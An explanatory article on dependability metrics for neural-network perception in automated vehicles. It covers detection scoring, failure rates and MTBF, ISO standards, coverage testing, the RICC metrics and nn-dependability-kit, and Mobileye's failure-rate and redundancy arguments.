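# Dependability metrics for neural networks in automotive perception

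## Perception errors, failures and the usual measures of reliability

Automotive perception is the part of a driver-assistance or automated driving system that turns sensor data into a description of the road scene, such as where other vehicles and pedestrians are, which signs apply and where the lane runs. Manufacturers widely use neural networks for this task. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable parameters, called weights, which a training procedure sets using labelled examples. Engineers do not specify what a pedestrian looks like, so a perception network can miss one even when the software runs as written and every chip works as designed.

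Dependability metrics are meant to measure how far people can rely on a perception network. Researchers disagree about which metrics do this. Some score separate qualities of the network and its data, such as how well the network still detects objects in fog. Others want a failure rate, like the one an engineer would quote for a pump. Still others accept a metric only as one piece of evidence in a structured safety argument. All of them borrow terms from object detection and reliability engineering, and the two fields' terms do not fully correspond.

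### From a camera frame to the brakes

Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026), in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, describe the standard design of an automated vehicle as a chain of four modules: sensing, perception, planning and control. The perception module takes in camera images and passes a list of detected objects to planning.

For each frame, the camera delivers a grid of pixel values, which the detector passes through layers of small arithmetic units called neurons. In a typical design, the last layer outputs many candidate boxes, each with a position in the image, a class such as "car" or "pedestrian", and a confidence between 0 and 1. A clean-up step deletes the candidates below a chosen confidence and keeps one box where several cover the same object. The remaining list might contain a car at 0.97, another car at 0.88 and a pedestrian at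 0.62 near the right-hand kerb.

A tracker then compares this list with the lists from earlier frames. It links boxes that seem to belong to the same object and uses them to estimate the object's speed and direction. Trackers usually wait for a few matching boxes before they accept a new object and keep an object for a few frames after its box disappears, so a pedestrian missed in one frame tends to stay tracked. The planner takes the tracked objects, often merged with radar or lidar data, and picks a path and a speed. The control system turns these into steering and braking.

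Objects missing from the list and false objects on it can both cause harm. The hazard analysis by Pavlitska and colleagues includes collisions after the network fails to detect an object in unfamiliar conditions, and wrong manoeuvres caused by a false obstacle.

### Scoring a detector

A false negative is a real object that no predicted box matches, and a false positive is a predicted box that matches no real object. Counting either requires ground truth, a reference description of the scene, which for camera images is usually a set of hand-drawn boxes.

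Matching predicted boxes to true ones requires a rule, because they almost never coincide exactly. The usual rule is based on intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Suppose the true box around a pedestrian is 40 pixels wide and 100 high, and the predicted box is the same size but 10 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 30 × 100 = 3,000 pixels and together cover 4,000 + 4,000 − 3,000 = 5,000, so the IoU is 0.6. This is a correct detection if the test requires an IoU of at least 0.5, but if it requires 0.7, the same output counts as two errors, a missed pedestrian and a false detection. *Towards Dependability Metrics for Neural Networks* (Cheng, Nührenberg and colleagues, 2018) uses IoU under its other name, Jaccard similarity.

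Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that match a real object. Recall is the share of real objects that have a matching box. Both depend on the confidence threshold below which the system discards boxes. In a hypothetical test set with five pedestrians, a detector outputs six pedestrian boxes. The table lists these boxes in order of confidence, with both scores recomputed after each one.

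| Confidence of the box | Matches a pedestrian? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | yes | 1/1 = 1.00 | 1/5 = 0.20 |
| 0.90 | yes | 2/2 = 1.00 | 2/5 = 0.40 |
| 0.80 | no | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2/5 = 0.40 |
| 0.60 | yes | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/5 = 0.60 |
| 0.40 | no | 3/5 = 0.60 | 3/5 = 0.60 |
| 0.30 | yes | 4/6 = 0.67 | 4/5 = 0.80 |

With a cut-off of 0.5, the detector finds three of the five pedestrians and raises one false alarm. With a cut-off of 0.25, it finds four and raises two false alarms. No cut-off recovers the fifth pedestrian because the detector draws no box there.

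Average precision condenses the table into one number. Each newly found pedestrian raises recall by 0.2, and average precision is the sum of these steps, each weighted by the precision at that point: 0.2 × (1.00 + 1.00 + 0.75 + 0.67) ≈ 0.68. Mean average precision (mAP) is the average over all classes. If cars score 0.90 and cyclists 0.55, the mAP for the three classes is 0.71. Some benchmarks also average over several IoU requirements. mAP is useful for ranking detectors, but it summarises behaviour over the whole range of cut-offs, while a vehicle on the road uses one particular cut-off.

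The terms "false negative" and "false positive" can also describe the behaviour of the whole vehicle. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the safety framework behind a BMW system that drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h while the driver may look away. The paper calls it a false negative when the vehicle does not react to an actual object, and a false positive when it reacts to an imaginary one.

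The difference in level can change the numbers enormously. In a worked example from the same framework, three sensors watch for pedestrians and the vehicle brakes if at least two of them report one. Over 1,000 encounters the sensors miss the pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times. Werling and colleagues turn these counts into estimated miss probabilities p₁ = 1/1002, p₂ = 2/1002 and p₃ = 3/1002, a statistical correction that keeps zero observed misses from counting as perfection. The probability that at least two sensors miss the same pedestrian is then

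p = p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵,

or about one encounter in 90,000. The figures are illustrative, and the formula holds only if the sensors fail independently of one another. If heavy snow degrades the camera and the lidar at the same moment, the vehicle will miss more pedestrians than this.

### Faults, errors and failures

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives two definitions of dependability. The original is the ability to deliver service "that can justifiably be trusted". The alternative supplies a criterion: a system is dependable if it can keep the frequency and severity of its service failures within acceptable limits. A dependable system may therefore fail, and somebody has to decide how often is acceptable.

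Dependability in this sense covers availability, reliability, safety, integrity and maintainability. Reliability is the continuity of correct service, and safety is the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and surroundings. A system can be safe without being reliable, as with a vehicle that never leaves the garage and so delivers no service.

Avižienis and colleagues also distinguish between failures, errors and faults, terms that people use interchangeably in everyday speech. A failure is an event in which the delivered service departs from correct service. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized" cause of an error, and it stays dormant until it produces one.

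A missed pedestrian illustrates how a fault can lead to an error and then a failure. Suppose the training images contain almost nobody pushing a bicycle across a road at dusk, and the resulting weights respond only weakly to such a figure. This weakness is the fault, and it may lie dormant for months. One evening, a man pushes his bicycle across the road. The detector gives him a confidence of 0.2 and the clean-up step deletes his box, which leaves an error in the object list. The error goes no further if the radar picks him up or the detector finds him in the next few frames. Otherwise, the planner receives data showing an empty lane and the vehicle does not brake, which is the failure.

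Whether a missed detection counts as an error or a failure depends on where one draws the system boundary. For a supplier who delivers only the network, the object list is the service, so an object missing from it is already a failure. A failure rate for the network and a failure rate for the vehicle are therefore different quantities, even when both cover the same period of driving, and this difference causes much confusion about perception metrics.

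The scheme is harder to apply to a network than to ordinary software for two further reasons. An engineer can usually find the faulty line behind an ordinary bug, but the fault in the network example, gaps in the data, is only hypothesized. Calling something a failure also requires some notion of correct service, which normally comes from a specification. *Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications* (Cheng, Diehl and colleagues, 2017) points out that a neural network's training data form an implicit part of its specification. Because that part is implicit, nobody can look up whether it includes the man with the bicycle.

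Werling and colleagues give an example of an explicit requirement: the system shall detect a pedestrian within 50 m, with an error of at most 1 m in the measured distance along the road. They write that no current perception system can meet this requirement with probability 1, and that intensive testing will always reveal violations. If so, the next step is to ask how often violations occur.

### Failure rate and mean time between failures

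The failure rate λ is the number of failures per hour of operation. Mean time between failures (MTBF) is the average operating time from one failure to the next. If a test fleet drives 6,000 hours with four failures, the estimated rate is 4/6,000, or about 0.00067 per hour, and the estimated MTBF is 1,500 hours. When the rate is constant, MTBF = 1/λ, and the probability of driving t hours without a failure is e^(−λt).

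An MTBF is an average, though it is easy to misread as a guaranteed lifetime. Werling and colleagues give one failure every 1,000 hours as an example of an acceptable rate for a lane-keeping system with a driver ready to take over. At that rate, the probability of driving ten hours without a failure is e^(−0.01), about 99%, but the probability of driving 1,000 hours without one is e^(−1), about 37%. A fleet of 10,000 such vehicles, each driven for an hour a day, would average ten failures a day. Field tests can confirm a rate of this size, but the far lower rates that a vehicle without an attentive driver needs are much harder to demonstrate.

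The usual measures of reliability only work if people can recognise a failure when it happens. This is rarely a problem for a pump, but it is harder for a perception network. Suppose a pedestrian is in view for four seconds of video at 30 frames per second. The detector misses him in six scattered frames out of 120, and the tracker bridges the gaps. This could count as six failures, one or none, since a count per frame gives six and a count of vehicle reactions gives none. If the network misses a pedestrian who is in no danger, the vehicle's log may not show the miss, because there is no ground truth on the road to compare with.

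Interpreting a failure rate also requires knowing the operational profile, which is how often each condition occurs in real use. Suppose 5,400 of the fleet's 6,000 hours were in daylight, with one failure, and 600 were at night, with three. The night-time MTBF is then 200 hours. For a customer who drives half the time at night, the same network and test results give an estimated MTBF of about 390 hours, compared with 1,500 for the fleet. Avižienis and colleagues allow for this when they tie the acceptable frequency of failures to "a given use environment".

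Some software engineers have doubted that such statistics apply to programs. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001), a NASA tutorial on testing aviation software, states that the statistical methods that work well for physical devices do not apply to software. This is partly right, because software does not wear out, and the same input to the same program normally gives the same output. But a network in a vehicle on the road does not receive the same input twice. Werling and colleagues treat missed pedestrians as random events for roughly this reason. That seems right, but the resulting rate depends on both the network and the roads, so it may change if the vehicle moves to another city.

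Finally, the system and its surroundings have to stay the same while the operating hours accumulate. Manufacturers retrain perception networks, and each retraining replaces the weights that produced the earlier record. Surroundings also change, so hours collected before electric scooters became common are weak evidence of reliability on streets where there are many.

### What ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 cover

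Two international standards cover different parts of the safety of vehicle electronics. ISO 26262 deals with faults, such as a memory chip that corrupts the object list. These can be random hardware failures or systematic mistakes in hardware or software. Engineers identify hazards, set a safety goal for each, and assign an Automotive Safety Integrity Level from A, for the lowest risk, to D, for the highest. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) explains that the level determines how rigorous testing and documentation must be. The standard assumes that the intended function is safe. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), also known as ISO 21448, covers functional insufficiencies, meaning limits of specification or performance that can cause harm although nothing is broken. The missed man with the bicycle falls under this standard. Its introduction gives the inability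 to perceive the environment correctly as an example, notes the relevance to machine learning, and includes the insufficiencies of AI-based algorithms in the standard's scope.

The boundary is partly a matter of convention. ISO concedes that functional insufficiencies could be interpreted as systematic faults, but justifies the separate standard because they need different measures. In the broader vocabulary of Avižienis and colleagues, the gap in the training data would be a fault. Werling and colleagues complain that keeping the two frameworks consistent takes extra work. They also object that under ISO 26262 engineers are expected to resolve every error they identify, which does not suit a perception system with rare but unavoidable misses. A later document, ISO/PAS 8800, adapts both standards to machine learning. ISO lists the 2022 edition of ISO 21448 as due for revision.

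### Why branch coverage does not carry over

Developers of conventional safety software use failure rates, but they rely more on testing a program against its requirements and then measuring how much of the code those tests exercised. They measure this because untested code may do something nobody asked for. For the most critical aviation software, the guidance document DO-178B requires a measure called modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). ISO 26262 also has a requirement for structural coverage in software unit testing, and *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) keeps that requirement in its proposed adaptation of the standard to trained models.

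A decision is a branching point in a program, and its conditions are the true-or-false terms inside it. MC/DC requires tests showing that each condition can independently change the decision's outcome. Hayhurst and colleagues illustrate this with the decision "A or B", for which three tests are enough: A true and B false, A false and B true, and both false. Only A differs between the first and third tests, and the outcome changes with it. The second and third tests show the same for B.

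Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) is attractive because it needs far fewer tests than checking every combination of conditions. For a decision with n conditions, the strict form of MC/DC needs at least n + 1 tests, whereas testing every combination needs 2ⁿ if the conditions are independent. Some aviation software contains decisions with more than 36 conditions. For 36 conditions, the minimum is 37 tests instead of about 69 billion, which would take nearly 22 years at 100 tests a second. A more permissive variant needs only twice the square root of n, rounded up, or 12 tests for 36 conditions, according to *Modified Condition/Decision Coverage in the GNU Compiler Collection* (2025).

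Code coverage is a poor measure of how thoroughly a neural network has been tested. In 2017 Cheng and colleagues attributed this to the activation function, the formula that each neuron applies to the weighted sum of its inputs. If the function is a smooth curve such as the arctangent, the network contains no if-then-else branches, so one test achieves full coverage. If it is the popular ReLU, which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero, every neuron contains a branch, and the number of branch combinations doubles with each added neuron. Their 2018 paper repeats the point and adds that typical networks may have millions of neurons.

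The second half of this argument is a little loose, because MC/DC exists so that nobody has to test every combination. Under a literal reading of MC/DC, a ReLU neuron is a decision with a single condition, so it needs one test with the neuron on and one with it off. A single image sets the state of all neurons at once, so the number of tests need not grow exponentially. It is the number of combinations that grows exponentially, and Cheng and colleagues count 2²⁵⁶ on-off patterns in a single layer of 256 neurons. An engineer can therefore choose a criterion that is achievable but nearly meaningless, or a demanding one that no test set will satisfy.

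Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) is weak evidence about a neural network because the network's neurons have no assigned meaning. In ordinary code, a programmer writes each condition to separate one case from another, and an inspector can trace it back to a requirement. Decision trees are also trained models, but they have explicit branches of this sort, so MC/DC applies to them directly. *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems* (2018) notes that engineers can only try to reconstruct a neuron's meaning afterwards by reverse engineering, and for that reason doubts that covering a network's internals brings much direct benefit. A test that switches a neuron on and off does not show that the network works at dusk, for example.

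Coverage of the surrounding program code is even worse. *DeepXplore* (2017) tested a range of networks and found that, in every one, ten random inputs executed 100% of the code lines but activated at most 34% of the neurons. The code only multiplies and adds, so any input executes all of it. *DeepXplore* proposed counting activated neurons instead, and other researchers have built variants closer to MC/DC. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes these variants as tests of how changes in one layer's neurons cause changes in the next. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) accepts that such tests can hint at systematic errors, but argues that structural criteria ignore the statistical nature of a network's behaviour.

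In 2017, Cheng and colleagues proposed dropping MC/DC for neural networks and proving safety properties mathematically instead. They tested this on a network that predicts motorway manoeuvres from 84 input values, computing the maximum leftward speed it could suggest when another vehicle was on the left. This took 5.4 seconds for the smallest network, of size 4 × 10, and 3.7 hours at 4 × 50. At 4 × 60 the search for the maximum ran out of time, although they could prove the weaker claim that the speed never exceeds 3 m/s in about three hours. Networks trained on the same data also differed in whether they satisfied the safety property. A camera image has hundreds of thousands of input values or more, and by the following year the same research group was looking for metrics it could feasibly compute for networks of that size.

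## First view: measure separate quality attributes of the network and its data

The proofs on motorway networks came from a group at fortiss, a research institute of the state of Bavaria. In 2018 Cheng and colleagues from the same group, now with a co-author at the car-parts supplier Denso, took a different approach and proposed eight metrics for neural networks. They saw "an urgent need for an adequate set of metrics" and required each one to be efficient to compute, even for a network with millions of neurons. For seven of the eight, the paper also advises developers on what to change when the score is poor.

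That advice is the best argument for the attribute view. Suppose a test fleet finds that a network misses one pedestrian every 500 hours. The developers know there is a problem, but not whether to collect more images at dusk, train with noisier images or look for a faulty pattern the network has learned. Separate scores can narrow down the options, and developers can compute them before any car drives. In the earlier example of the man pushing a bicycle, a count of training images by lighting and type of road user would have exposed the gap, but only if developers had counted people with bicycles as a separate type.

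### The four attributes and the eight metrics

Cheng and colleagues sort their metrics under four attributes, which they abbreviate as RICC:

- Robustness is how well the network withstands distorted images and adversarial ones, which somebody has manipulated to mislead it.
- Interpretability is how far people can understand what the network has learned.
- Completeness is how far the training data cover all important scenarios.
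- Correctness is the network's ability to do its perception task without errors.

All four attributes have roots in the group's earlier work, and three have counterparts in its 2017 paper on motorway networks. In that paper, Cheng and colleagues started from the goals of certifying ordinary software: a valid specification, an implementation that people can understand, and a correct implementation. The last two goals correspond to interpretability and correctness. Completeness corresponds only loosely to validity, because the 2017 paper proposed checking the training data for bad examples, such as risky driving that a network should not imitate, while completeness concerns missing examples. None of the eight metrics measures whether the data contains bad ones.

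| Metric | What it measures | Attributes it serves | How to improve the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario coverage | Share of all pairs of operating conditions, such as rain with a curve, that occur in the data | Completeness, correctness | Collect the missing scenarios |
| Neuron k-activation | Share of the on-off combinations of k neurons in a layer that the data produce | Completeness, correctness | Add inputs that produce other combinations |
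| Neuron activation pattern | Share of images from one scenario in which the number of active neurons is far from the usual number | Robustness, completeness, interpretability | Find out why these images differ |
| Adversarial confidence loss | Worst drop in the network's output under a set of image disturbances, averaged over images | Robustness, correctness | Train with disturbed images, or use training methods with provable bounds |
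| Scenario-based performance degradation | Accuracy, MTBF or a similar figure, split by scenario or discounted for missing scenarios | Completeness, correctness | No advice |
| Interpretation precision | Of the image areas on which a detection depends most, the share that lies on the object | Interpretability, correctness | Add images of the object in other surroundings |
| Occlusion sensitivity | Share of the object's area where a small obstruction sharply lowers confidence | Robustness, interpretability | Add images of partly hidden objects |
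| Weighted confusion | Classification errors weighted by severity, with a pedestrian taken for background weighing most | Correctness | Add examples, or penalise severe errors more in training |

The group kept the metrics computable by counting small combinations instead of complete ones. For example, the layer of 256 neurons has 2²⁵⁶ on-off patterns but only 130,560 on-off states of neuron pairs, which a computer can check off one by one.

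Some of the metrics are only loosely linked to their attributes. Six of the eight are supposed to serve correctness, but developers can compute scenario coverage without running the network, so the score can be perfect even if the network misses every pedestrian. Developers can also raise the neuron k-activation score by adding test images, without changing the network. Such scores are still useful because a good result on varied images is more convincing than the same result on repetitive ones. But they are evidence about the data, and conclusions about the network require a further argument.

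Cheng and colleagues call their set of metrics "complete", by which they seem to mean that it has at least two metrics for each RICC attribute. It does, but they do not argue that dependability has only these four attributes. At the end of the paper they name a "complete and validated" set as their ultimate goal, so they evidently considered the work unfinished. Validation would be the harder part, because it would require showing that networks with better scores make fewer dangerous errors.

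### nn-dependability-kit

In *nn-dependability-kit*, Cheng, Huang and Nührenberg (2018) turned part of the proposal into open-source software. They arranged the metrics by the development phase in which engineers need them.

During data preparation, engineers must make sure that the labels are correct and that the images cover the conditions in which the vehicle will drive. The goal of correct labels partly overlaps with the 2017 concern about bad examples. The tool computes scenario coverage and suggests which combination of conditions to record next. During training and validation, engineers look at the success rate in each scenario and use the interpretation and occlusion metrics to see what the network's decisions depend on. In testing, they add disturbances such as haze to the images and measure the loss of confidence. In operation there is no ground truth, so the software compares the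 network's neuron activations with patterns recorded in training and warns if it finds no match.

The testing phase can also include mathematical proof if a requirement is stated precisely enough. One of the paper's examples is a network that picks which vehicle an adaptive cruise control should follow. The network has a fixed number of input slots for detected vehicles. If there are ten slots and the camera system finds eight vehicles, slots nine and ten stay empty, and the network must never choose either of them. The tool searches for any input within given bounds that leads to this mistake. Cheng and colleagues show how to set up the search but do not report what it found.

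They connect the phases in a diagram of goals, assumptions and evidence, drawn in a notation that engineers use for safety arguments. So within months of proposing RICC, the group was already treating its metrics as parts of such an argument, although it warned that the diagram may not be complete.

### Reported use

The best-known application of the kit is described in the least detail. The developers report that a proprietary version was used in work on an Audi motorway driving component for level 3 automation, in which the vehicle drives itself under limited conditions and a human must take over on request. In the paper's abstract, they claim that the kit helped "improve the quality" of the component, but in the main text they claim only that it helped people understand that quality. They give no before-and-after scores and do not describe anything Audi changed. An Audi–fortiss research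 project supported the work. Because this is the developers' own account of a satisfied partner, it does not amount to a test of the metrics.

*Application of the Neural Network Dependability Kit in Real-World Environments* (Sahu, Vállez and colleagues, 2020) is much more specific about two other applications, neither in a vehicle. One network screens photographs of the retina for signs of diabetic eye disease. The other uses fixed cameras in road tunnels to detect pedestrians and stationary vehicles.

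The tunnel project comes close to what the 2018 paper promised. When the developers added noise to the images, the network's confidence fell by 95% on average. They retrained with noisy images and obtained two candidate networks. One coped better with snow and haze, and the other with noise from the camera hardware. Weather reaches only the cameras near the tunnel's ends, while hardware noise can affect all of them, so the developers chose the second network. The finished system outperformed the older software in a working tunnel. The project is a good example of a metric leading to a decision, but weaker evidence that the metric made the tunnel safer, because a neural network might have outperformed the older software without the metric.

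The retina project raises doubts about how to interpret neuron k-activation. In the 2018 proposal, a higher score is better. The retina developers started with a network pre-trained on everyday photographs, which scored high. As they trained it on retina images, the score rose and then kept falling. They took the fall as a good sign that the network was losing features it had needed only for everyday photographs. They then removed 74% of the network, which kept similar accuracy and needed less than half the time per prediction. Their interpretation may well be right, but if a low score can mean either a poor test set or a well-focused network, a developer cannot tell which from the score alone.

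Both teams selected only three of the eight metrics from 2018: the two neuron metrics and the loss of confidence under disturbance. They skipped scenario coverage, one because the retina images had few labels and the other because a tunnel hardly varies. They also skipped mathematical proofs because they did not understand the networks' features well enough. Sahu and colleagues, some of whom worked at fortiss, present the projects as success stories and credit the kit with making the networks more accurate and robust. However, they did not develop a comparison network without the kit, so the projects are at most a partial validation.

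### What later lists add and drop

If RICC were complete, later authors should have arrived at roughly the same list, and they did not. Sämann, Schlicht and Hüger (2020), in *Strategy to Increase the Safety of a DNN-based Perception for HAD Systems*, work from the supplier Valeo and from Volkswagen, start from what is wrong with neural networks and name five limitations:

- Lack of generalization: performance drops when the data differ from the training data, as when a network trained on European cities drives in Asia.
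- Lack of robustness: performance drops when something disturbs the input, such as dust or a squashed insect on the lens.
- Lack of interpretability: nobody can rigorously explain which features and rules led to an output.
- Lack of plausibility: the network reports things that cannot be true, such as a pedestrian of impossible size, or states high confidence in a wrong output.
- Lack of efficiency: the network needs too much time, memory or computing power.

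Two of the RICC attributes, completeness and correctness, are missing because Sämann and colleagues place them elsewhere, in a chain of cause and effect. Poor data are one cause of a limitation, which stays hidden until particular data trigger it and it produces an error, such as a missed detection. Some errors then lead to a failure of the vehicle. This is tidier than RICC, which lists a cause (incomplete data), some properties of the network, and an effect (errors) side by side.

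The added attributes, plausibility and efficiency, are also useful. A computer can check plausibility on the road, for example by flagging a five-metre pedestrian as wrong without needing ground truth. Efficiency matters because a slow network can deliver a correct object list too late, and a large one may leave no room for a second network as a backup. Efficiency was a key requirement in the tunnel project, and the neuron metrics ended up providing information about it, although RICC does not include it.

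Sämann and colleagues claim that their five categories cover the limitations of neural networks comprehensively, but they acknowledge gaps in measurement. They distinguish metrics for prediction quality, efficiency, data and safety, and write that safety metrics, which draw on the network's internal workings (for instance through heat maps), are "hardly researched". They also knew of no solid approach to measuring how well a dataset covers the input space, although the RICC paper had proposed an approach two years earlier.

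Standards bodies have also published lists of quality attributes. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) reproduces the international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 unchanged. An annex uses a vehicle with a camera-based perception network as an example and identifies seven properties: specifiability, interpretability, generalization, domain shift, robustness, diversity and confidence. Pavlitska and colleagues omit interpretability when they summarise this annex.

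Specifiability is a new attribute. It concerns how to specify what a pedestrian looks like in an image, which is the implicit specification problem again. The annex breaks it down into factors including the amount of data, dataset coverage and label quality, so it partly covers completeness. Diversity matters when several networks are meant to back each other up, and concerns whether they differ enough in design or training data to avoid making the same mistakes. The list depends on the application. For a warehouse robot, the same annex drops generalization, diversity and confidence and adds verifiability and transparency.

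ISO/PAS 8800, the 2024 document on artificial intelligence in road vehicles, also describes safety-related properties. ISO (2024) says they can be used to build a convincing safety claim and already lists the document for revision. According to Pavlitska and colleagues, the properties that concern the model itself include robustness, generalization capability, reliability, predictability, bias and fairness. They find this list too broad for vehicle perception. The table includes it alongside the other lists.

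| Property | RICC | Sämann and colleagues | TR 5469, camera example | PAS 8800, model-related |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Yes | As errors that follow from limitations | No | Reliability comes closest |
| Completeness | Yes | As a cause of limitations | Partly, under specifiability | No |
| Robustness | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Interpretability | Yes | Yes | Yes | Elsewhere in the document |
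| Generalization | Only through the data | Yes | Yes, with domain shift separate | Yes |
| Confidence | No | Under plausibility | Yes | No |
| Plausibility of outputs | No | Yes | No | No |
| Efficiency | No | Yes | No | No |
| Diversity | No | As a remedy | Yes | No |
| Predictability, bias, fairness | No | No | No | Yes |

Robustness is the only property in every column, and interpretability is the next most common. *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025), a paper on the safety of automated driving, likewise names robustness, explainability and the black-box character of the models as the themes of all related publications. However, papers that use the same terms can draw the boundaries between them differently. Rain is a scenario in the RICC paper's completeness metric. Sämann and colleagues treat a change of weather as a matter of generalization, but raindrops on the sensor as a matter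 of robustness. A single test on rainy images could therefore count towards three attributes, and a developer who reports three good scores may be relying on much the same evidence for each.

### Ranking the limitations by risk

None of these lists ranks its entries. In April 2026, Pavlitska and colleagues tried to rank the five limitations listed by Sämann and colleagues, using two established procedures. The hazard analysis in ISO 26262 rates how severe an accident would be, how often the situation arises and whether a driver could still control it. The threat analysis in ISO/SAE 21434, a standard for vehicle cybersecurity, rates the impact of an attack and how feasible it is.

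In their threat analysis, Pavlitska and colleagues rate every scenario based on poor generalization or poor robustness as a high risk. In one such scenario, a sticker on a vehicle makes the network detect an empty road. They rate the scenarios for interpretability and plausibility as medium risks, and those for efficiency as medium or low. In the hazard analysis, they do not consider poor interpretability directly hazardous, but it makes other weaknesses harder to find. They consider implausible outputs a fairly small safety problem and a larger security problem, because an attacker could cause them deliberately.

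They acknowledge the main weakness of this ranking, which is that the levels are their own judgement, made without accident data or a wider group of experts. Some of the judgements are easy to question. In the hazard analysis, they assume that a driver may be able to regain control after an implausible output, but for robustness they assume that no driver is there to take over. A false obstacle would look worse in a vehicle without a driver. They also rate it as easy for an attacker to slip manipulated images into the training data, but how easy this is depends a good deal on where a manufacturer gets its images. The high rank of generalization and robustness is plausible, but another team could reasonably produce a different order.

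Even a reliable ranking would only help developers choose which attribute to work on first. To know when to stop, they would need pass marks, which the eight metrics of 2018 lack. An August 2024 draft of ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), later ISO/PAS 8800, has a subclause on metrics and threshold design. But as *What's Really Different with AI?* explains, ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that engineers have analysed the safety of the whole system and set requirements for it before they turn to the network. A pass mark for robustness would then have to follow from a requirement on the vehicle, such as a maximum rate of failure to brake for pedestrians.

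## Second view: measure how often perception fails

If a vehicle requirement sets a maximum rate for some dangerous event, the most direct way to set a pass mark for perception is to measure perception in the same unit. Nobody can convert an mAP of 0.71 into a number of crashes, but a rate of one crash-causing miss per million hours only has to be multiplied by the hours the fleet drives.

A failure rate also allows a comparison with human drivers. Mobileye, which develops driver-assistance and automated driving systems, relies heavily on this comparison. In *The Challenge of Supporting AV at Scale*, its chief executive, Amnon Shashua, starts from US figures of 3.2 trillion miles driven and about 6 million accidents with injuries a year. At an assumed average speed of 10 mph, that is roughly one such accident every 50,000 hours. He then imagines 100,000 driverless shuttles, each on the road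 for five hours a day. If their MTBF is ten times the human figure, the fleet has an accident every day. At 100 times, it has one about every ten days, and at 1,000 times, about every hundred days. Shashua concludes that an operator needs an MTBF at least 1,000 times the human figure, or 50 million hours.

The human benchmark depends on the assumed speed and, even more, on the choice of event. At 30 mph, the same accident figures give about 18,000 hours instead of 50,000. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), an earlier Mobileye paper, assumes that speed and uses fatal accidents as its benchmark.

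| Source | Event | Average time between events for human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Mobileye | Accident with injuries, US | 50,000 hours |
| Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues | Fatal accident, US | 1 million hours |
| Werling and colleagues | Severe or fatal injury, motorway traffic jams (illustrative) | 6.7 million hours |

Engineers can also combine rates across components and situations. To get an injury rate, they can multiply how often a dangerous situation arises by the fraction of those situations in which perception fails and the fraction of those failures that injure somebody. They can add the injury rates from different situations. There is no comparable rule for combining a scenario coverage score with an occlusion score.

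### What Mobileye counts as a perception failure

Counting failures requires first deciding which misses count, as with the pedestrian missed in six of 120 frames. Mobileye counts a perception error only if it "inevitably leads to a crash", and keeps a separate MTBF for driving policy, the part of the system that decides what to do.

Mobileye separates perception from driving policy because perception has a ground truth. Two people will agree on whether there is a car ahead, but they may disagree on whether to yield to it. Reducing perception errors also always improves the vehicle, whereas a driving policy can become too cautious, for instance by crawling past every parked car in case a child runs out. For driving policy, Mobileye therefore uses formal rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which define safe distances and how a vehicle must respond when a distance becomes unsafe.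 Mobileye aims for a driving policy that never causes an accident, so the failure rate it has to measure is that of perception.

Mobileye justifies the metric by pointing to errors that are easy to recognise, but the metric counts only those that would inevitably have led to a crash, which are much harder to identify. Ground truth shows whether a car was there, but not whether missing it would have made a crash inevitable. That depends on the speed, how long the miss lasted and whether the other driver could swerve.

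*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (Weast, 2020), a paper from Intel, Mobileye's parent company, offers a more workable criterion. It counts a sensing failure only if the failure affects the vehicle's ability to follow the RSS rules. Missing an object 50 m off the side of the road does not count, because the vehicle would have driven the same way. Engineers could apply this criterion to recorded drives by computing the required response from both the ground truth and the network's output, then counting the cases in which the output calls for too little braking. The count would include some misses that don't end in a crash, so the criterion is stricter than Mobileye's definition. The count would also depend on what RSS assumes about other drivers, such as how hard the car in front can brake.

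Weast does not count false detections as safety failures. He argues that unnecessary braking is merely uncomfortable as long as the drivers behind keep a safe distance, but he also writes that human drivers often follow too closely. BMW's framework is stricter and treats unnecessary hard braking as a hazard with its own safety requirement.

### Two independent channels

Fifty million hours is far more than a test fleet can drive, and the count may have to start again after a software update. Mobileye tries to avoid this by dividing perception into two channels. The company's *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020) describes one channel that uses only cameras and another that uses only radar and lidar. Each has to detect everything and build its own model of the surroundings, whereas many developers merge the data from all three kinds of sensor into a single model. Mobileye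 ran a separate fleet of development vehicles for each channel, which makes a failure rate for a single channel meaningful. In a finished vehicle, a camera miss need not cause a crash, because the other channel may find the object.

If the channels fail independently, the probability that both fail is the product of their separate probabilities. Weast sets a target of 10⁷ hours for the whole sensing system and gives each channel an MTBF of only 10⁴ hours, which he multiplies to get 10⁸. A fleet of 100 vehicles could demonstrate 10⁴ hours in a few months. Some of his other calculations are wrong, though the errors do not affect the main argument. At 30 mph, 10⁷ hours is 300 million miles, not 30 billion, and 10⁸ hours is 2,000 times the human figure, not 10,000. Mobileye's *True Redundancy* claims a similar reduction in validation data, from hundreds of millions of hours for a merged system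 to tens of thousands per channel.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues add that engineers can test perception on recordings. The perception software has little effect on what a camera records, so engineers can run each new version on the same labelled data. Recordings do not work for testing driving policy, because other drivers react to what the vehicle does.

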